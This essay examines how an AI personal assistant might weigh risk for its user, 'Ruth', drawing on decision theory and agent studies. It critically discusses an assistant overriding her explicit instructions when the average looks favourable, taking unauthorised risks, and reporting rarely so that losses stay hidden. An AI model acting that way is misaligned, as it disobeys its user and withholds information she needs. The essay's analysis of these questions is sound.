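She argues for taking the user's side because it would be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they did not control and that make sense only from the designer's perspective. This argument depends on the disputed premise that responsibility belongs with the users. She puts more trust in liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and large companies should not impose one view on questions about which reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people disagree about how cautious to be, so each person should decide for herself. Users are also closer to the harm. They choose to switch the software on, may see what happens, and have to live with the memory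 of it.

Thoma gives less weight to the objection that a fixed setting would be paternalistic. Imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make, and the two sides disagree about whether it was. The objection is weakest for the lane change, where both options endanger other people and not the car's user. It is hard to see why a driver's distaste for the worst case should decide how many strangers die. Ruth, however, should plainly decide for herself whether to insure her own house.

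One of Thoma's arguments for taking the designer's side is that designers decide thousands of cases at once, and would have to ignore consequences they can foresee to act as a cautious user's proxy. Another argument draws on moral luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin pointed out in a 2015 paper that two people may use identical cars in identical ways, and only one may meet the stumbling pedestrian. Blaming only that person seems unfair, so they proposed that all users share the responsibility. Thoma adds that the maker could bear it instead, and that whoever bears it has some claim to have the decision framed from their perspective.

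Even if the software acts for both users and designers, Thoma argues, they could negotiate a compromise only after agreeing on whether they are negotiating about one case or a hundred thousand, which is the point at issue. She adds that if cautious users have their way, more people will almost certainly die across all cases, while if designers have theirs, companies and governments will control decisions that individuals used to make, in ways that many of those individuals would reject on reflection. Clatterbuck and colleagues have the same worry about agentic AI in general, that a few companies could end up making choices that millions of people now make separately, with little democratic oversight.

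The two sides agree when users' choices affect one another. Self-driving cars that coordinate can prevent traffic jams, and Thoma observes that every driver has reason to want this. Effects between users might also count against assistants that take more risk than most people do. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare these assistants with Chicago traffic moving 20 miles an hour over the limit, where cautious drivers have to speed up to be safe. A developer has to look across all its users to notice such effects, whatever attitude to risk it gives each user's assistant.

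For an assistant like Ruth's, most of these arguments favor counting only the user's own decisions. The money is hers, she made these choices herself before she had an assistant, and they rarely endanger anybody else. But Thoma's user faces one choice at a time only because Thoma picked choices that are rare. Ruth's assistant can add up everything it decides for her, instead of judging each warranty separately, and still leave out other people's decisions.

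### Three views on deciding for somebody else

An assistant that acts for Ruth alone still needs an attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma compares the answers open to someone who believes reasonable people can differ in how cautious they are. Her example is a choice between a treatment that will certainly shorten a patient's life by two years and one that has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The risky treatment loses fewer years on average, 1.8, but a patient who values every year equally could sensibly refuse it. Suppose a doctor has to choose for the patient.

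- On the permissive view, the doctor may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including the doctor's own.
- On the required view, there is one attitude that the doctor must apply whatever the patient's is, such as risk neutrality or the greatest caution that is still reasonable.
- On the deferential view, the doctor must apply the patient's own attitude, or the best available guess at it.

Philosophers have conflicting intuitions about choosing for others. Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to the people we choose for, while Luc Bovens finds it reasonable to choose more cautiously than those people would for themselves, because a person may not want a disaster on her watch. Neither view fits ordinary behaviour well. A 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People are sometimes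 more cautious for others than for themselves, and sometimes bolder.

Two arguments support deferring to a person's attitude to risk. If that attitude helps to determine which gambles are good for her, ignoring it works against her interests. And if her autonomy deserves respect, the decision-maker should choose as she would. *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* extends the usual case against medical paternalism, arguing that doctors should respect a patient's attitude to risk as well as her views on which states of health are worse. It adds that her view of her own attitude matters too. If Ruth buys warranties but wishes she were not the sort of person who does, an assistant that copied her would be deferring to a habit she disowns.

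Thoma doubts that these arguments work if caution is only a means to other ends. A shopper may habitually take the left of two identical lettuces, but nobody wrongs her by handing her the one on the right. On Thoma's argument, Ruth may be glad to have somebody bolder act for her, even if caution is part of her character.

It can also be unclear what deferring to someone means. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious about each investment and also cautious about how much she will have at retirement. Choosing safe investments respects her caution about each one but makes a comfortable retirement less likely, so her adviser cannot defer to both preferences. An assistant has the same problem when Ruth tells it to be careful.

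### When her attitude is unknown or other people's differ

If the assistant knows nothing about Ruth, Buchak thinks it should assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seat belts in her carpool are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop for repairs and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues, who report the example, object that this counts only the harm from taking risks. A saver whose adviser is too cautious loses a chance of a larger pension, which is a financial loss just as losing some of her savings would be. *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht, 2021) goes further and argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for somebody even if it is also worse on average, most plausibly when all of the person's options are bad.

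In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argues that taking a risk for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people. To see the connection, we can treat Ruth's possible futures as different people, with the assistant deciding how much the unlucky one should get. This is a useful way to think about her year, but it doesn't allow the assistant to treat different users as possible futures of one person, because only one of Ruth's futures will happen, whereas the users who lose are all real.

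Deferring to several people at once can produce an odd result. Suppose that Ann prefers a sure $45 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, and Ben prefers that gamble to a sure $55. One coin decides the gambles in both of these plans:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann $45, Ben $100 | Ann $45, Ben $0 |
| Plan 2 | Ann $100, Ben $55 | Ann $0, Ben $55 |

Ann and Ben both prefer Plan 1, but Plan 2 pays $10 more in total whichever way the coin lands, and its payouts are no more unequal. Thoma reports that Blessenohl and others have proved that conflicts like this arise for anyone who both follows people's unanimous preferences, whether those people are cautious or bold about risk, and always prefers the option that is sure to turn out better overall. The conflict would disappear if one attitude to risk, such as risk neutrality, were applied to everybody.

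A health service with one budget might take that as a reason not to defer. An assistant's developer has little reason to, because Plan 2 is better overall only if it doesn't matter who gets the money. On heads, Ann gets $55 more under Plan 2 and Ben gets $45 less. They asked for Plan 1, and neither would value the $10 gain in their combined total.

### Representative or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the right view depends on the assistant's relationship to its user. A representative, such as a lawyer or a personal assistant, speaks for a client and has a special duty to act as the client would. A tool is anything a person uses to get a result, and they place doctors and travel agents closer to this category. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in Ruth's name, perhaps without saying that it is software, represents her badly if it takes risks she would not take,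 so the natural rule is to defer to her attitude to risk. It is much less clear that a tool has to share her attitude, as long as it delivers what she wants and she can tell beforehand how it will behave.

The same assistant can be both a representative and a tool. It represents Ruth when it tells her landlord that she will accept a later repair in return for a lower rent, but it is closer to a tool when it compares warranties. Thoma thinks deference matters more when the decision-maker takes over a choice that the person would ordinarily have made. Ruth used to decide about her warranties herself, so Thoma's distinction supports a fairly strict rule of deference even in the warranty case.

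A developer who treats the assistant as a tool also doesn't have to add all users' decisions together. Clatterbuck and colleagues model such tools on the short menu of funds in a workplace pension, where experts choose a few levels of risk and savers pick one. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab for portfolios with 30%, 60% and 80% in shares. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000, $676,000 and $892,000 respectively, with largest losses along the way of 14%, 32% and 44%. Experts set those options for everybody, but each figure describes the results for one saver, which is what a saver needs to know.

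## When adding up risks betrays the person, and how to agree on a policy

An assistant that adds up only Ruth's own decisions can still run risks that she would never have agreed to. Suppose it declines the warranty on her new dishwasher because the year's total looks good, and the dishwasher breaks in April. Whether she has a fair complaint depends on her circumstances and on what she told the assistant, and a good average settles neither. The assistant may set aside her reluctance to risk each single loss when five things are true:

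1. The decisions are many and alike, so luck evens out and past cases show the odds.
2. Their outcomes add up for her, so a gain in one makes up for a loss in another.
3. She would endorse the total if she saw it.
4. She can bear the losses on the way.
5. She has given the assistant the authority to decide like this.

Calculation and observation can help the assistant with most of these, but only Ruth can give it authority.

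### Thirty warranties

Suppose that over a year shops offer Ruth 30 warranties at $40 each, and each covers a 5% chance of a $300 repair. Buying them all costs $1,200. If she declines them all, her repairs cost 30 × 0.05 × 300 = $450 on average, so she saves $750. If the breakdowns are independent, her year looks like this:

| Repairs | Chance | Repair bill | Compared with buying every warranty |
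|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | $0 | $1,200 better off |
| 1 | 33.9% | $300 | $900 better off |
| 2 | 25.9% | $600 | $600 better off |
| 3 | 12.7% | $900 | $300 better off |
| 4 | 4.5% | $1,200 | the same |
| 5 or more | 1.6% | $1,500 or more | at least $300 worse off |

Declining leaves her worse off in about one year in 64, by an average of about $375 in those years. If she could find $1,500 in a bad year, is comfortable with the results in this table, and has told the assistant to go ahead, it should decline the warranties.

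Ruth's loss aversion doesn't explain why she buys warranties at these prices. With a λ of 2.5 and accurate odds, declining a single warranty is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 2.5 × 260 = +5.5 to her, so she should decline it even when she judges it alone. Wrong beliefs about breakdowns are a likelier explanation. Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, studied the purchases of almost 20,000 households from an American electronics retailer. The average buyer of a television warranty paid $90 or more to avoid a 7% chance of losing at most $400, which is an expected loss of at most $28. They estimated that buyers treat a 5% chance of failure as though it were 13%, and that ordinary risk aversion plays almost no part. If Ruth believes the chance is 13%, she expects a $300 repair to cost her $39 on average, so a $40 warranty looks nearly fair to her even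 without loss aversion.

Their model did not account for loss aversion separately, so the 13% may include some of its effect. But they also ran an experiment with about 1,000 people, who guessed on average that 14% of televisions fail, when the true rate was about 5%. Median willingness to pay for a warranty was about half as high among people who learned the true rate as among those who didn't. Huysentruyt and Read (2008), in *How Do People Value Extended Warranties?*, also found that consumers greatly overestimate how often products break and what repairs cost, but concluded that these errors alone do not explain why people buy warranties. In their surveys, the decision depended on how bad a breakdown would be, not on how likely it was.

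The assistant should therefore tell Ruth the failure rate before it infers anything about her attitude to risk. If she then stops buying warranties, there is no preference for the assistant to override.

It should also check that the offers are alike. Rabin and Bazerman say that extended warranties pay out about 20% of what customers pay for them, so many of them are a worse buy than Ruth's, which pay out 37.5%. But Abito and Salant note that 20% to 30% of washing machines fail within four years. A four-year plan that cost $40 and covered a 25% chance of a $300 repair would be worth $75 on average, and the assistant should buy it. Under a sensible rule, the assistant would compare each warranty's price with the odds of a repair instead of refusing every warranty.

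### A single house sale

Now suppose the assistant is handling the sale of Ruth's house. A cash buyer offers $300,000. If she waits, she has an even chance of getting $340,000 or $270,000, which is $305,000 on average.

She will sell very few houses in her life, and the $750 she saves on warranties would cover little of a $30,000 shortfall. Reasonable attitudes to risk also lead to different answers. If she has $50,000 besides the house, logarithmic utility favors waiting, while a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3 narrowly favors taking the cash. The assistant's odds are also less reliable, because nobody has data on repeated sales of this house. The assistant should set out the two options and leave the choice to her.

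The size of the stake matters more here than how rarely the bet comes up, so the assistant could treat a one-off bet with $40 at risk like a warranty.

### Health and friendship

The assistant also books Ruth's appointments. Packing them tightly saves her 20 minutes each time but makes her late 2% of the time. Over 100 bookings, she saves about 33 hours and is late about twice. If one of those times is a friend's funeral, the hours she saved don't make up for it, and they do nothing for the friend's family.

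*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on personal agents that act for one user over a long time, describes a better way to handle this. In its example, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The agent first looks for a later departure, and if neither commitment can be moved, it asks the user to decide.

Adding up risks is still useful when health is at stake, but the total is usually a reason for more caution. A choice with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident looks negligible, but making a hundred such choices brings the chance to about 1%. An assistant should tell Ruth this figure, but it shouldn't offset the injury with the money she saved and report that she is ahead.

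### Selling everything after the third loss

Ruth may sincerely approve a long series of bets that she won't finish. Suppose she approves a hundred plays of her coin but gives up after her third loss. She plays about six times on average, so her average gain falls from $5,000 to $300, and her chance of ending with a loss rises from 0.04% to 31%.

The same thing can happen with Ruth's savings. In the earlier example, shares lose money in about 45% of months. If she sells everything after the third losing month, she has a 96% chance of selling within a year and giving up the long-run gain that was the assistant's reason for buying the shares.

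The assistant could buy fewer shares, so that a bad month is small enough for Ruth to sit through. She will probably earn more from a modest plan she keeps to than from a bold one she abandons in March. Ludwig and colleagues describe a financial consultant who did something similar in the first trial of Save More Tomorrow, a scheme by Thaler and Benartzi in which workers agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. The consultant's software usually recommended saving the maximum the plan allowed, but he had noticed that the average worker who heard this advice did nothing. He therefore asked people how much more they were willing to save, and capped the recommendation at an increase of 5% unless they wanted to go further.

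### A repair in the week the rent is due

The 1.6% chance of a bad year doesn't account for when the bills arrive. Suppose Ruth has no spare cash and sets aside $100 a month, which is what the warranties would have cost her. Repairs are equally likely in any month. If one comes in January or February, or a second comes before June, she won't have saved enough to pay for it. In about 29% of years, she gets at least one bill that her fund can't cover when it arrives. If her rent is due that week, she may have to borrow at a high rate or miss the rent.

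Starting the year with $300 in the fund cuts the chance of a shortfall to about 5%. So the assistant could keep buying warranties until she has saved $300, and longer for anything she could not go a week without.

Rabin and Bazerman make the opposite point about people with little money. Somebody who regularly pays for poor-value cover because she cannot afford a loss has less left for the surprises it excludes, such as an eviction notice or a doctor's bill. Both points are right, and which one applies depends on the size of her cash reserve. Without a reserve, a single repair can do real damage, but buying warranties for years may help keep her from ever building one.

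### "Always buy the refundable fare"

Suppose Ruth takes 20 train trips a year and has told her AI assistant always to buy refundable tickets. A refundable ticket costs $30 more, and she cancels about one $200 trip in 20, so refunds average about $10 a trip. The assistant calculates that refundable tickets cost her a net 20 × (30 − 10) = $400 a year.

She may have a reason for her instruction that the assistant doesn't know. Perhaps her father is ill and she expects to cancel far more often this year. Even if she has no such reason, the ticket money is hers and she has said how to spend it. The assistant should buy the refundable fare, tell her once what the rule costs, and ask whether she wants to keep it.

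Language models vary in how they treat a conflict like this. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. In about a quarter of later choices, a person's instructions and her past choices led the agent to different predictions. Given both in these cases, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one running on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Following the past choices instead was harmless in the experiment, where the instructions were only a guide to what each person liked. With Ruth's fares, an agent that did this would be disobeying her.

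### Misjudging her and acting without permission

An assistant can misjudge Ruth, for example by assuming she would like the year's total when she would hate it. Even if it judges her perfectly, it may still have no right to act, just as a friend who knows which sofa you would love has no right to order it with your bank card.

Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an account on which paternalism is interfering with a person's autonomy without her consent because one believes it will benefit her. They think paternalism can be a worry whether she values her caution for itself or only as a means to other things. An emergency can outweigh the worry if there is no time to ask. Warranties are never that urgent, so an assistant should ask Ruth even if it is sure she would agree.

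Permission doesn't excuse every misjudgement either. If Ruth tells the assistant to do whatever is best overall, and it drops her car's liability cover because the premiums exceed the average payout, it has done something she can't reasonably have meant. Rabin and Bazerman want people to stop worrying about most risks, but even they make an exception for life-changing losses and give this kind of cover as their example.

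Permission also affects who is responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that when an agent acts as its user would, the two act together and the user shares the credit and the blame. If the agent takes far greater risks than the user can identify with, the user may be right to deny responsibility. Ruth can easily deny responsibility for the broken dishwasher if she never heard of the plan, but hardly if she approved it.

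### What she can claim after a loss

If Ruth agreed to the plan and 5% was a fair estimate, she accepted the cost of the $300 repair in advance. The assistant should promptly tell her what happened and let her change her mind, but nobody owes her a refund. If the estimate was careless, for instance because the assistant judged dishwashers by figures for televisions, the company that runs the assistant should pay at least part of the bill.

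If Ruth had told the assistant to buy the warranty and it didn't, the company owes her $260, the cost of the repair minus the $40 she would have paid for the warranty. The company might reply that the assistant ignored her wishes on all 30 warranties and still left her $900 better off over the year. That reply uses broad bracketing to excuse disobedience. The $900 was already Ruth's, so the company would be compensating her with her own money. Similarly, under American trust law, a trustee generally can't use the profit from one breach of duty to reduce what the trustee owes for the loss from another.

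The reply has some merit, since she would have $900 less if the assistant had always followed her instructions. But if the company could always offset losses against gains, it would risk nothing by ignoring users whenever the average favoured it. Having to pay for each unauthorised loss gives the company a reason to ask first.

Wu and colleagues propose insurance for losses like these. Companies could put up collateral, and users could buy cover for specified failures, including cases where an agent acts against its user's intentions. The policy would have to define failures that somebody can verify, and claims would need evidence such as a record of the agent's actions. A user's intention is hard to prove afterwards. If Ruth has only ever said "be careful", she and the company could argue indefinitely about whether she would have taken the risk. A written agreement about warranties would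 settle that question. A payout can't undo every harm, and Wu and colleagues treat insurance as a supplement to technical safeguards.

### A risk policy agreed in advance

A risk policy is a rule that a person sets in advance for a whole class of risky choices. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo argued that treating each problem as unique makes people too cautious about single risks, and also too optimistic about their own plans because they ignore how similar plans turned out in the past. A policy helps with both, because whoever writes it has to think about the whole class of choices and look up how such choices usually turn out.

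Kahneman later recommended risk policies in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The study-guide publisher LitCharts gives two of his examples: always take the highest possible deductible (the excess) on insurance, and never buy extended warranties. According to reader's notes on the book by Margin Notes, he recommends the attitude "you win a few, you lose a few" only when the gambles are independent, the losses don't threaten a person's total wealth and the chance of winning isn't tiny. These limits largely overlap with having many similar decisions and being able to bear the losses. Kahneman's readers were deciding about their own money, but an assistant that adopts his advice for Ruth also needs her permission.

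Her policy on warranties might read:

- **What it covers:** decline a warranty if the repair would cost $500 or less and the warranty costs more than one and a half times the average repair bill it covers.
- **Exceptions:** always cover the boiler, always buy refundable fares, and ask about anything that affects health, work or a promise to somebody else.
- **Reserve:** put the price of each declined warranty into a separate account, and start declining once it holds $300.
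- **Loss limit:** stop and ask when the year's repairs reach $1,200.
- **Revoking it:** Ruth can cancel the policy at any time, and the change applies from the next decision.

Before Ruth agrees to the policy, she should know that cancelling it won't undo what the assistant has already decided. Abito and Salant observe that shops usually offer a warranty right after the customer decides to buy the product, so she may have no later chance to cover a dishwasher that the assistant left uncovered.

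The loss limit also lets her check the assistant's odds. If the 5% failure rate is right, her repairs reach $1,200 in about 6% of years. If appliances really fail 15% of the time, declining every warranty loses her $150 a year on average, and repairs reach the limit in about 68% of years. The fourth repair is a good time to look at the failure rate again. The assistant shouldn't start buying every warranty automatically at that point, because if the rate was right, four repairs don't make a fifth more likely. But a limit that protects her rent money should take effect without a discussion.

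A policy can also be reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into crypto, but does not have to help him do it. If Ruth's policy required the assistant to drop her liability cover, the assistant could refuse and leave her free to cancel the cover herself.

### Asking the question both ways

Before she signs, Ruth should see the choice both one warranty at a time and as a yearly total, because either view alone would sway her. A $40 warranty next to a $300 repair looks like cheap protection, while the year's total makes declining look almost free and hides how bad a single week could be.

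People find totals hard to judge without help. Rabin and Bazerman report that Benartzi and Thaler asked three groups whether they would take Samuelson's coin bet once, and whether they would take it a hundred times. Acceptance rose from 64% to 75% among evening MBA students and from 43% to 66% among coffee shop customers, but fell from 77% to 50% among undergraduates. In a second experiment, undergraduates could play 150 gambles for real money. Together, the gambles had an average gain of $6 and a one-in-300 chance of an overall loss. Only 49% accepted, and the students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was one in four. When they saw a picture of the possible results, 90% accepted.

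Whoever draws a picture that changes so many answers has a lot of power. To test roughly whether people's views are settled, Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a small random sample of users other framings of the same choice and seeing whether they change their minds. For Ruth, the assistant could ask again in a month, this time starting with the worst year in the table. If she gives the same answer, the assistant can reasonably rely on it. Otherwise, it should keep the policy narrow and go on asking.

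It could also draft the policy for her. In the experiment by Ellis and Huang, an agent with a person's 13 past choices predicted 74% of her later ones, an agent with only her written instructions predicted 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about her predicted 65%. An agent with two past choices did as well as one with the written instructions, if those choices came from the harder questions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, the agent predicted 73%. People's own instructions were about 240 characters long, compared with 1,550 for Claude's, and relied more on words like "highest" and "chance" than on "expected value".

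These gains are small, and all the choices were single lotteries. A policy drafted from such choices would predict how Ruth chooses one gamble at a time, which is the habit in question. The assistant would need to include choices between whole years, like the two options in the warranty table, and then ask her to correct the draft. She should also see sample decisions based on it, because people are poor judges of how accurately an agent will choose for them. When participants had to choose between the agent with their choices and the agent with their instructions, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

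Save More Tomorrow suggests that many people will accept such an arrangement if somebody talks it through with them. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 wanted a consultant's help. Among those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% agreed to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase.

### Agents that pause at a limit

A policy works only if the assistant stops where it should. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a planned share purchase would be fine for one user but would push another's portfolio past the limit she had chosen. The agent pauses her order and asks her, even though she had told it to buy. The limit applies to everything she holds, so the agent has to check her whole portfolio to notice the problem.

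Some companies already sell agents that consult the user before certain decisions. Wu and colleagues describe Meta's Muse, which asks permission before it sends messages or makes purchases, and OpenAI's dots, which refers decisions that need human judgment to the user. They expect agents to take over more of these decisions in stages. At the highest stage, people mainly check results afterwards, settle disputes and update the policy. Users can revoke the agent's authority at every stage.

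The same authors propose scoring agents by the net value they deliver minus a penalty for the human effort they require. Every extra question lowers the score unless it improves the result. This is a fair way to count nuisance, and it favours agreeing on a policy, since one careful conversation in January replaces 30 interruptions. But the formula has no term for permission, so an agent that took an unauthorised risk and got lucky could outscore one that stopped to ask. Developers who train agents on such a score would need to treat the user's limits as fixed rules, so that saved effort could never make up for breaking one.

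### How often to report

Ruth's policy also needs a rule about how often the assistant reports the results to her. Suppose each report compares her repair costs with what the warranties would have cost over the same period. The warranties would have cost $100 a month, so a monthly report shows a loss if she had even one repair. A quarterly report compares her repairs with $300 of warranties, so it takes two repairs to show a loss.

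| Reports | Chance of at least one report of a loss during the year |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 79% |
| Quarterly | 20% |
| Yearly | 1.6% |

Her money is the same in every row. If she drops policies when she sees losses, as the research on myopic loss aversion suggests she might, yearly reports would help her keep this one. If each loss hurts her when she hears about it, fewer reports also spare her some pain. Shortform, which sells book summaries, lists "Check your stocks only once a quarter" among the rules for escaping narrow framing.

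But an investor who sets herself that rule knows what information she is skipping. An assistant that reports once a year because Ruth tends to panic is managing her feelings, and it may be hiding things she needs to know. If her shares fall by 30% in February and she means to use them for a deposit in June, a report in December is too late. If the assistant has the failure rate wrong, rare reports let the mistake continue for longer. The company behind the assistant also benefits from rare reports, because users can't complain or leave over a loss they haven't heard about.

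Not telling Ruth can also change what she does with her money. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a worker whose employer enrols her in a pension plan without her noticing. She has less at the end of each month and may borrow more without realising why. If Ruth doesn't know that her dishwasher has no cover, she may spend the money the assistant was counting on for repairs.

Ruth should therefore choose how often the assistant reports to her, after seeing something like the table above. She should be able to open the full record at any time and see every repair as well as the total. Whatever schedule she chooses, the assistant should tell her at once when she has to find money, when losses reach her limit or when it discovers that its odds were wrong. Without these exceptions, a yearly summary would amount to concealment, even if every figure in it were accurate.

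### Whether people choose differently for others, and will let software choose

People who decide for somebody else seem to feel losses less. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) ran a large experiment with real money on a random sample of the Danish population. Participants took the same risks for others as for themselves when no option could lose money, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. Using a statistical model, Andersson and colleagues attributed the difference to lower loss aversion. In the published version, they say this fits the idea that loss aversion is a bias driven by emotions, which are weaker when the money is somebody else's.

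On that reading, Ruth gains by letting someone else decide, because that person will be calmer than she is. But participants may have taken more risk because the loss would not be theirs. Both explanations predict the same choices, and only the first would justify treating the riskier choice as better for her. The mixed results in Polman and Wu's meta-analysis suggest that the Danish finding may not hold everywhere.

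Unlike the Danes, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 treated a person differently from themselves in the token gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, which had no losses. We can't tell from the Danish experiment how an assistant would treat Ruth's losses.

People's willingness to hand decisions to software may depend on how the choice is framed. In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let participants delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even if the AI had already done better at the task. When poor performance cost them money from a sum they already held, they chose the two about equally often. The pattern held across tasks of different difficulty and for different sums, and Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to people being more attentive when they can lose. In *Casting out the devil with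 Beelzebub?* (2024), a German laboratory study of the same question, however, loss aversion apparently did not make people more willing to use an algorithm.

The American experiments suggest that a company could win Ruth's permission by describing the policy as a way to stop losing $750 a year instead of a way to save it. The tasks in those experiments rewarded skill, though, so they don't show whether she would let an assistant gamble for her. The loss wording might lead her to a better decision if it works by making her pay closer attention, but her consent should count for less if it only frightens her into agreeing. The assistant can ask her both ways, and it should act on the policy only if she agrees both times.
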